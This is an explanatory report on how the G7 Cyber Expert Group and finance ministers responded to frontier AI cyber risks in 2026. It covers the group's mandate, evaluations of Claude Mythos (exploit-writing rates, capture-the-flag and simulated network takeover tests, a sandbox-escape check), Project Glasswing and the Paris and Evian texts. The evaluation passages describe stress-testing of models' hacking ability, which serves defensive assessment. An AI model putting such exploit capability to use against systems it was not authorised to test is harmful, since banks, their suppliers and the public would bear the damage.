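# The G7 Cyber Expert Group's work on cyber threats from frontier AI after the May 2026 finance communiqué

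## The G7 Cyber Expert Group and the terms used in its work

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) is a committee of finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from the G7 countries and the European Union. It advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity, writes short guidance papers for the financial sector, and runs exercises in which the authorities practise handling a large cyberattack together. It cannot make rules for banks or AI companies. In May 2026, weeks after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, the ministers and governors looked to the group for help with the risks from such models.

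### The finance track and its yearly presidency

The G7 is an informal group of seven advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Each calendar year, one of the seven holds the presidency, which means it hosts the meetings, supplies the resources and sets the agenda. France holds the presidency in 2026, and the United States will hold it in 2027.

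Separate tracks of ministers (finance, trade, foreign affairs and others) prepare the leaders' yearly summit. The finance track, which brings together finance ministers and central bank governors, is the original core of the G7, since governments created the forum in the 1970s to deal with the oil crisis and monetary instability. France scheduled the 2026 meetings of ministers and governors in Washington in April, Paris in May, the United States again at the end of August, and Bangkok in October, according to the French Treasury's press kit, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026). Guests in Paris included the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Andrew Bailey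 attended as both Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB.

Cyber risk was on the French agenda before the Paris meeting opened. The French Treasury ranked it first among the operational risks to finance, which come from failing systems and processes rather than bad loans or falling markets. Its reasons were that financial firms increasingly depend on outside technology suppliers and that attackers are getting better.

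### Origin, members and chairs

The G7 founded the group in 2015, during Germany's presidency. According to the U.S. Treasury's October 2016 press release, *Treasury and Federal Reserve Support Adoption of The G-7 Fundamental Elements*, the group's original task was to survey how each member approached cybersecurity in finance and then send recommendations to the ministers and governors. Sarah Bloom Raskin, then Deputy Treasury Secretary and co-chair of the group, said the members were working together because cyber threats cross national borders and no country can deal with them alone.

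In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It was one of a series of thefts involving SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Reuters' *G7 sets common cyber-security guidelines for financial sector* presents the G7 Cyber Expert Group's first guidelines, published that October, as a response to those thefts. The thefts explain the urgency of the guidelines, but not the creation of the group, which was formed in 2015.

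*G7 Cyber Expert Group*, a page on the website of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, gives the fullest public account of how the group works. The group has eight member jurisdictions, including the European Union. Germany sends delegates from the Bundesbank, the Federal Ministry of Finance and the financial supervisor, BaFin, and the other members also draw their delegates from financial authorities. The group usually meets five times a year and regularly talks with the financial industry. AI developers and national cybersecurity agencies are not members, which matters because assessing threats from frontier AI depends on knowing what the newest models can do.

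The Bank of England and the US Treasury have co-chaired the group since it began and supply its secretariat. In December 2025 the co-chairs were Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank's Executive Director for Supervisory Risk, and Cory Wilson, a Deputy Assistant Secretary at the Treasury, according to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*. The G7 presidency changes hands every January, but the group's leadership stays with the Bank and the Treasury. This gives its work some protection, because G7 initiatives can fade when the next host has other priorities.

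The Bundesbank now describes the group's mandate as permanent. In November 2021 the mandate still needed renewing, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen endorsed the renewal at a meeting of ministers and governors, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2021). In 2027 the United States will hold the G7 presidency while co-chairing the group. Francis Brooke, performing the duties of Deputy Secretary, said in a July 2026 release from the U.S. Treasury (2026) that the department looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group.

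### How the group publishes, and what force its papers have

The G7 asked the group for a report, the group drafted eight principles, and the ministers and governors endorsed them on 7 October 2016, alongside the IMF's annual meeting in Washington, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 countries endorse fundamental elements of cybersecurity*. These principles were the first in the Fundamental Elements, the group's series of short guidance documents on cyber resilience. The group also issues one-off statements, including one on AI in 2025 and one in January 2026 on the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

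The group has a page on the US Treasury's site rather than its own website, and the British government keeps its own collection of the papers, *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). Members also publish the group's news separately. When the group announced in July 2026 that it had held an exercise, the Banque de France's *Le groupe d’experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026) had much the same text as the American release, but in French and with a quotation from a French official instead of Brooke's.

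None of these papers is binding. The U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases New Reports on Ransomware and Third-Party Risk*, from 2022, describes the whole Fundamental Elements series as "non-prescriptive and non-binding". The group claims even less authority for its one-off statements. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) wrote that its AI statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", and the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) repeated the sentence in its paper on quantum computing.

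Press coverage can make the group's papers sound binding. Reuters reported in 2016 that the guidelines "instruct" governments to police their own readiness and that of the companies they regulate, although officials in the same story called them non-binding principles. An unnamed Treasury official told Reuters, more realistically, that the purpose was to get regulators and firms in different countries to approach the risks in the same way and use the same vocabulary. The papers can still influence national rules. The Bank of England and BaFin supervise banks at home and may later adopt a principle that their staff negotiated in the group, though each authority decides for itself whether to do so.

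Binding requirements come from national authorities and the European Union. The EU's main instrument is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For Britain, Bailey (2026) points to two sets of requirements in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, a reply to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The operational resilience framework is based on the assumption that disruption will happen and requires firms to limit its impact. The Critical Third Party regime covers suppliers that HM Treasury designates as critical to the financial sector. On 9 July 2026, Bailey expected designations within days.

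### The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group is a separate body with a confusingly similar name. It dates from 2024, when Italy held the presidency, and first met in Rome that May. It brings together the national cybersecurity agencies, and its chair changes with the presidency, so the French agency, ANSSI, took over on 1 January 2026, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. Its remit covers the whole economy, including telecoms networks, small businesses, connected devices and all critical infrastructure.

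The Cyber Expert Group and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group have both published on quantum-resistant encryption and taken up AI. The Working Group met in Paris on 27 May 2026, eight days after the finance ministers had finished there, and issued a declaration that ANSSI (2026) attributes to the agencies collectively. In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) observed that AI tools for finding flaws make it more important to fix the most critical ones first. The declaration does not mention the Cyber Expert Group or banks.

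The agencies hold much of the threat intelligence and technical skill, while the financial authorities know which systems are essential to the economy and have powers over the firms that run them. The drawback of this division of labour is that, at G7 level, the two sides sit in different groups with different chairs. Within a single country they can talk directly. Bailey, for example, describes the Bank of England as relying on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for intelligence and expertise.

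### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and frontier models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break into or disrupt a system. For example, a bank's web server might mishandle an oversized message and run code hidden inside it. The mishandling is the vulnerability, and a message built to trigger it is an exploit. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. In this example, it might be a few lines of code that reject messages above a certain size.

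The "time to exploit" is the gap between the day a vulnerability becomes public and the first confirmed attack that uses it. A flaw that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure is called a "zero-day", because defenders have had no days to prepare. The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap has shrunk markedly in recent years and that zero-days have become much more common. Its data start in 2018, so the trend was under way well before the models that alarmed ministers in 2026.

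After a patch is released, systems remain vulnerable until their users install it. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work back to the flaw. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, raised this risk in the speech *Agents of change*. The risk is a reason to install patches at once, but a bad update can do as much damage as an intruder. Breeden's example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. It was an update to security software, not a fix for a flaw, but it still shows why banks need to test patches before installing them, which takes time.

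A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because it is general-purpose, it can turn out to be an effective hacking tool even if its developer did not set out to build one. Bailey told Parliament that the skills that make a model a good programmer, such as reasoning about code, using tools, recovering from mistakes and keeping at a long task, are closely linked to those for finding and exploiting flaws. Which models count as frontier changes as others advance. By July 2026, Bailey was writing that Mythos, the first model at its level of cyber capability, was no longer the only one at that level. Breeden estimated that the most capable open models, which anyone can download and run, were perhaps four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

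Third-party dependency means a financial firm's reliance on an outside supplier for software, cloud computing or other services. A bank can find and fix flaws in its own code, but it usually has to wait for a supplier to fix flaws in the supplier's product. The G7 Cyber Expert Group applied the idea to AI providers in 2025. It reasoned that the harm from an incident at a widely used provider would depend on how critical the service is and whether customers could switch to another provider.

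### How a cyber incident spreads through finance

Financial firms rely on one another and on the same suppliers, so trouble at one of them can spread to others that nobody attacked. If hundreds of banks run the same software or rent computing from the same cloud company, an attacker who finds one flaw there may be able to use it against all of them on the same day. A bank that cannot send payments leaves the firms expecting them short of cash, and those firms may then fail to pay others, even if every firm in the chain is sound. Depositors and lenders who cannot tell which banks are in trouble have reason to withdraw from all of them, and banks that need cash quickly may have to sell assets cheaply, which lowers the value of similar assets elsewhere. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warns of payment disruption, cash shortages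 and forced sales if an incident hits several institutions at once.

The evidence for this sequence varies by link. On payments, Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 outage in the Bank of England's system for large sterling payments and a February 2025 outage in TARGET, the euro area's equivalent. Both were technical failures, not attacks, and neither set off a panic. They support the part of the account about payments but do not test the part about confidence. In a 2016 speech, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Sarah Bloom Raskin*, Raskin illustrated the whole sequence with a fictional example from the television series *Mr. Robot*, in which hackers encrypt a giant bank's data and markets freeze the next day. Her own estimate was more sober and probably more useful. She said an outage lasting from a few days to weeks would leave only the most critical payments moving, by manual workarounds, while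 wages went unpaid, small firms lost access to credit and house sales stalled.

AI could also cause system-wide disruption without an attack. Bailey argued that if new models find far more vulnerabilities than before, banks and their suppliers will have to install far more patches, faster and with less time to test each one. Some of those patches will fail. When many firms rush changes to connected systems in the same weeks, the patches themselves can cause outages.

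## Claude Mythos and the alarm among financial authorities

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. A small team at the company had spent several weeks using it to search real software for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

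According to the post, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. People without security expertise might therefore be able to use such a model to attack a bank. Anthropic also wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack, so other developers could expect to reach the same ability as their own models improved.

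Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its files so that anyone could later confirm it had the findings at the time.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's starkest comparison between Mythos and its earlier models used Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had found a set of crashes in it, and Mozilla had since fixed the causes. According to the system card, the test report Anthropic published with Mythos, testers gave the new model 50 categories of these crashes and asked it to turn them into an exploit that ran code of its own. It had five attempts per category, or 250 in all. Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times and got partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had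 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

A real browser is harder to attack than the one in this test, because the testers left out the sandbox, a layer of protection that confines a hijacked web page, along with other defences. Nearly all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those two, Mythos still did better than the older models.

In a broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 got past tier 2 only once, while Mythos reached tier 5 on ten targets, all fully patched. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a description, where Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

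The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its advantage disappeared on easier ones. On apprentice-level tasks it scored above 85%, roughly level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

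A real attack needs many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, although it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections rather than the industrial equipment.

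These networks had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos did better in a second round of tests in May. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber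 capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a new trend.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, mostly technology and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. JPMorganChase is the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and they share what they learn as far as they can. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and promised a public report within 90 days.

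The company's software monitors for misuse but does not block participants' requests, because a defender testing a system needs to do much of what an attacker does. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on who has access. Reports of unauthorised access through an outside vendor emerged within weeks. A briefing by the consultancy SingerLewak, *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), noted that as of 29 April Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what went wrong.

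The programme also posed a problem for financial authorities outside the United States, because a private American company was deciding which countries' banks could check their systems with the strongest tool available. No foreign bank was among the launch partners, and Japan soon sought access for its own banks.

The first results came out on 22 May, three days after the Paris meeting ended. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It also reported that one partner bank had used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

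Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. The model's count therefore overstates the number of serious flaws, though about 3,900 of the 6,202 would still be high or critical if the same rate holds for the rest.

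Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, subject to security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

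### From the announcement to the Paris meeting

In April, Bailey said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). Anthropic arranged to brief the FSB, which Bailey chairs, according to *UK AISI Evaluation*, a technology news brief by Tech Jacks Solutions that draws on the Guardian.

Ministers and central bank governors were in Washington for G7, G20 and IMF meetings in mid-April, about a week after the announcement. The fullest public account of their concern comes from Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister and minister for financial services. In *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, Katayama (2026) said on 22 April that the United States had already held discussions similar to those she was about to hold with Japan's largest banks. She added that the chair of the Eurogroup, the group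 of euro-area finance ministers, had expressed strong concern to her in person.

Two days later Katayama met the Bank of Japan, the country's three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the national cybersecurity office. They agreed to set up a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. Reuters' *Japan launches financial task force amid AI security fears* (2026) quotes her telling the meeting that this was "a crisis that is already at hand".

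Katayama was more tentative when she answered reporters that day. She said that banks had so far coped with enormous numbers of daily attacks, but that the authorities did not know what would happen if attackers were far more capable. She assumed that systems would be down for longer, but could not say where or how. The banks told her that there were limits to what any one of them could work out about the threat alone. Another finance minister had raised the idea of limiting the spread of such models, but Katayama doubted that this was possible, since a future model might be as freely available as the Linux operating system.

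After meeting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, Katayama reported on 12 May that the US Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She expected Washington to share with Japan what it learned. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury issued a joint warning to British firms.

The ministers arrived in Paris with test results to draw on and after a few weeks of talks, but without a detailed account of how an attack using such a model would unfold at a bank.

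### The figure of "exceeding 70 percent"

On 18 May, the first day of the Paris meeting, Katayama told reporters that American firms had identified capabilities at a fundamentally different level. These included "the ability to detect vulnerabilities with a probability exceeding 70 percent", according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's provisional English translation. She did not name a source. Two published results for Mythos are consistent with the figure, but neither matches her description of it as the probability of detecting vulnerabilities.

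In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. *Firefox 147*, a web page that describes the evaluation, gives the same percentage. The testers supplied the crashes, so the model did not have to find the flaws itself. The figure measures how often it turned known flaws into working exploits with some of the browser's defences switched off.

The other possible source is AISI's 73% on expert-level challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness that somebody has deliberately put in a system. Katayama's reference to American firms suggests the Firefox test, but the word "detect" fits AISI's challenges slightly better, so the source remains uncertain.

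In either case she described the result incorrectly. A detection rate is the share of a program's flaws that a model finds, and nobody can calculate it for real software because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. A listener in Paris could easily have concluded that Mythos had a 70% chance of finding a way into any given bank, which no published test supports. The correct description is still hardly reassuring, because exploits do the damage and the previous model had almost never managed to write one.

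### How much danger for well-defended banks?

Some software security specialists thought the alarm owed too much to Anthropic's publicity. Bruce Schneier, a prominent American security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also thought the publicity was mainly marketing, according to *Mythos報道の落とし穴* ("Pitfalls in reporting on Mythos"), slides by Teraoka (2026), a journalist at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

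Banks had a more specific reason for calm, because they have the monitoring, defensive software and security staff that AISI's simulated networks lacked. An outside tester quoted in Anthropic's system card also found that Mythos could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. In *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* ("Can financial institutions stop AI attacks with AI?"), a report from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, Kashiwamura (2026) stressed that nobody had established that the model could defeat well-defended systems, and advised speeding up defences rather than fearing AI excessively. In *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* ("Summing up the Claude Mythos commotion"), from the Daiwa Institute of Research, Sakamoto (2026) similarly held that firms needed to move faster but that the essential countermeasures had not changed.

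Schneier's claim about other models is partly right. Carlini and colleagues wrote that models already on general sale were extremely good at finding flaws, and that companies that had not tried them would probably find hundreds. But Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was also better at finding them. It identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, while an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 in Firefox 148, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. This was not a controlled comparison, however, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives other AI models some of the credit for its recent fixes.

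The evidence that Mythos was better at writing exploits is much stronger. ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 past flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Unlike the Firefox test, it leaves an important protective layer switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos took full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with its own software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

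It was also sometimes unclear which version of Mythos people were discussing. AISI had reported on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos. The Nikkei columnist Sudo (2026) cited this finding in *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな ミュトスで見えた新サイバー防衛* ("Don't fall into AI 'alert hell'") to show that progress was not limited to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later explained that some early tests had used a weaker, internal version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger. Even so, a second company so close behind gave bank supervisors more reason for concern.

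Schneier also found it suspicious that developers had patched so few of the flaws. Anthropic said that most were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing them, that it had probably not counted every patch, and that maintainers were overloaded. The overload is bad for banks whatever one thinks of Anthropic's publicity, because they depend on the same patches.

Breeden gave the best answer to the sceptics' point about well-defended banks in a speech at the end of June. She agreed that the basics of security mattered more than ever, but said they gave "only limited comfort". Financial stability also depends on quick patching at technology suppliers, energy companies and telecoms networks, which a bank does not control. She wanted authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before. A weakly defended supplier or a rushed patch could stop a bank's services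 without anyone breaching the bank itself. The authorities' case for acting therefore did not require a test showing Mythos breaking into a well-defended bank, and the sceptics are right that none had been published.

### Later models

The first Mythos went to about 50 organisations in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but was still well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic reported in a later card that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests. In *When machines attack*, a September paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) called frontier models "a game changer in the cyber threat landscape". From 6 October, Anthropic let qualifying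 security professionals apply for Mythos 5.1 through its wider access scheme.

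## What the Paris communiqué and the Evian summit asked of the group

The finance ministers and central bank governors who met in Paris covered the cyber risks of frontier AI in one 41-word sentence, at the end of paragraph 21 of the communiqué the G7 (2026) published on 19 May. The G7's leaders issued a shorter version of it at the Evian summit on 17 June. Officials from every member negotiate such texts line by line, so the verbs and qualifiers usually show what all of them were willing to agree to.

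The day before the communiqué came out, Japan's finance minister told reporters to expect concrete measures by the Evian summit, but the leaders' statement contained none.

### The cybersecurity paragraph

Paragraph 21 is in the part of the communiqué on new technologies in finance. The ministers and governors begin by promising to strengthen their "shared response capabilities" and the financial sector's preparedness for cyberattacks. This is the only promise in the paragraph that they make on their own behalf. They cite as an example a cross-border exercise that the authorities had completed.

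The ministers next addressed quantum computing. The main worry is that future quantum computers will be able to break the encryption that protects payments and bank records. They wrote that the G7 Cyber Expert Group was working on these risks with the Quantum Technologies Working Group, a body of the G7's central banks. All of paragraph 22 is about a report by that working group, so quantum computing got more space than AI-assisted attacks.

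The next sentence covers the Cyber Expert Group's general work, which is to "address" the management of cyber incidents, carry out "broader threat assessments" and take up other cybersecurity priorities. For this group, managing incidents mostly means working out how authorities in several countries respond together after an attack. The group had published principles on that in December 2025, and it is unclear from "address" whether the ministers now wanted another paper, more exercises or further discussion. It is also unclear what the threat assessments should be broader than.

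The French Treasury's press kit lists two aims for the French presidency's work on cybersecurity: a better shared understanding of cyber threats, and a framework for a coordinated response when incidents hit the financial sector. These aims match the threat assessments and the incident management fairly well, but they don't clarify what the "other" priorities are.

In the Paris communiqué, the G7 asked the group to map the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of AI, enhance information sharing and identify best practices.

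Mapping would mean working out where AI makes attacks on finance easier and where it helps defenders, who can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. This task covers AI in general, and frontier models appear only at the end of the sentence, where "recent developments" in them are the reason for the extra work.

The ministers did not specify who should share information with whom. Authorities could share it with one another or with banks, and AI developers could share it with both. Information from the developers, who are not members of the group, would probably be the most useful. On the day of publication, Katayama described the request much more narrowly, as information exchange among G7 experts.

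Identifying a best practice means picking out something that a bank or supervisor already does well and recommending it to others, without requiring them to adopt it. For example, one country's supervisor might have a good method for deciding which patches banks should install first.

Grammatically, the phrase "where appropriate" applies to information sharing and best practices but not to the mapping, so the mapping is the only AI task the ministers stated without a condition. They did not say who decides what is appropriate, but in practice the group presumably does.

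The ministers also used the present tense, writing that the group "is undertaking additional efforts", so they were describing work that had already started rather than asking for it. An early start is plausible, because Mythos had been public for six weeks and the group had earlier work to build on. The ministers' sentence begins with "Leveraging past work", which probably refers to the group's AI statement of October 2025. According to HM Treasury's (2025) summary, that statement encouraged authorities to monitor AI, work with companies and academics, and deal with new cyber risks early.

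If the work was already under way, though, it is hard to tell what the Paris meeting changed. At a minimum, ministers and governors endorsed what their own officials had begun.

### No model, deadline or promised report

The paragraph does not mention Mythos, Anthropic or any other model or company. That is reasonable, because a text about one product would have dated quickly. By the time of the meeting, the British government's testers had already reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos.

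It is harder to explain why there is no deadline, budget, planned publication or date for reporting back. The ministers and governors were quite able to set dates for other work in the same communiqué:

- They expected a report from the OECD on taxing the digital economy by the end of 2026.
- They scheduled a workshop on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders that are not banks, for the second half of the year.
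- They set 10 June for an event on financing critical minerals.
- They announced that an updated "AI dashboard" would come out in November, possibly with results from surveys of how businesses use AI.

The AI dashboard appears in paragraph 24, a separate passage on AI and the economy. There the ministers also welcomed talks between financial authorities and global financial institutions about the opportunities and risks of AI in finance. The communiqué gives a month for the dashboard's publication but no date for the work on AI-assisted attacks.

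Secrecy may be part of the reason. A detailed account of where an AI-assisted attack would hurt banks most would help attackers, so the group could reasonably keep it confidential. But it could still publish a general paper, and the central banks' quantum report shows that a G7 body can do so on a sensitive technology. Without a date or a promised product, nobody outside the group can judge whether its work is late.

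The ministers and governors issued a second communiqué under the same title on 19 May, after consulting their counterparts from Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. Its nine paragraphs cover the world economy and the imbalances between countries with large external surpluses and deficits, and do not mention cybersecurity or AI (G7, 2026). This is probably because of the timetable rather than any disagreement, as the session on new technologies took place on 18 May, the day before the consultations with the four partner countries. Still, those countries did not agree to anything on frontier AI in Paris.

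The main communiqué and the text with partner countries have identical titles, so they are easy to mix up. Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) quotes a line about best practices from the first and a line about the Middle East from the second, as if both came from one joint statement.

### The promise of concrete measures

Katayama briefed reporters on the evening of 18 May, before the communiqué came out. She named three models: Mythos, a forthcoming "Version 6" from OpenAI, and a new version of Google's Gemini that she expected a few months later. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she had told the meeting that the risks from these models required prompt patching, that like-minded countries should have access to the models so they could reduce vulnerabilities together,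 and that the G7 should give a united response to any attack. She wanted all of this decided by the Evian summit.

She then said the ministers and governors had agreed that experts would monitor cyber risks closely, that members would promptly share measures against them, and that the G7 would "develop further concrete measures toward the Summit in Evian".

A reporter asked what the G7 could do. Katayama said she could not go into detail because the ministers and governors had discussed the subject over a closed lunch under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. AI apparently took up more of the day than the hosts had planned. The French programme had reserved that lunch for global imbalances and scheduled new technologies for a 90-minute afternoon session that also covered financial stability and extreme weather.

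She said that cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would work intensively on measures over the coming month, and that she expected the discussions to become "considerably more concrete" by Evian. She also said it would be very interesting to see how much could go into the leaders' declaration, which suggests that little had been settled.

A day later, at a joint press conference with Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan, Katayama gave a more modest account. She again named Mythos, but now reported an agreement to strengthen information exchange among experts and to work on best practices. This is close to the wording of the communiqué, which had come out by then. The excerpts in the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) contain nothing further about concrete measures on AI.

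Jiji Press reported the stronger version on 19 May, stating as fact that the G7 nations would come up with "specific countermeasures" before the June summit and tying this to the development of Mythos. The agency gave no source. The most likely one is Katayama's first briefing, but the report omitted her doubts about the leaders' declaration.

The French press kit, written for the start of the meeting, falls somewhere between the communiqué and Katayama's first briefing. It says recent advances in frontier models suggest a possible "huge leap in capabilities to exploit cyber vulnerabilities". It lists responses to these risks among three priorities for financial stability, alongside cyber crisis management and extreme weather. It also describes a growing need for countries to find "suitable regulatory responses" to AI together, whereas paragraph 21 of the communiqué does not mention regulation.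 Like the communiqué, the press kit does not name a model.

The communiqué is better evidence of what all the members accepted, and Katayama's first briefing of what Japan wanted. The briefing also shows that at least one minister left the first day believing the experts had a month to produce something. The two accounts are compatible, since members can agree to work on measures without announcing them. But anyone who read only the press reports would have expected much more from Evian than the ministers had put in writing.

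### From Paris to Evian

On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how the suspension made the other members' dependence on American technology a leading topic of the discussions. On the last day of the summit, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, the first time founders and chief executives of AI companies had done so.

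The leaders adopted nine documents containing 182 commitments, 35 of them on critical minerals, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The request to the Cyber Expert Group is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), in a paragraph that also covers AI's effects on jobs and productivity.

| | Paris, 19 May | Evian, 17 June |
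|---|---|---|
| How the group comes to do the work | It "is undertaking additional efforts" | "We also ask the G7 cyber expert group" |
| Mapping AI's cyber risks and opportunities | Included | Left out |
| Information sharing and best practices | Included, "where appropriate" | Included, "as appropriate" |
| Reason for the work | Recent developments in frontier AI models | The same |
| The group's earlier work | A starting point | Not mentioned |
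| Technology companies | Not mentioned | Ministers and governors should involve them in wider talks on AI |
| National cybersecurity agencies | Not mentioned | Leaders encourage dialogue with "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups" |
| Quantum risks | Work by the group and the central banks | Reference to the central banks' report only |
| Deadline or publication | None | None |

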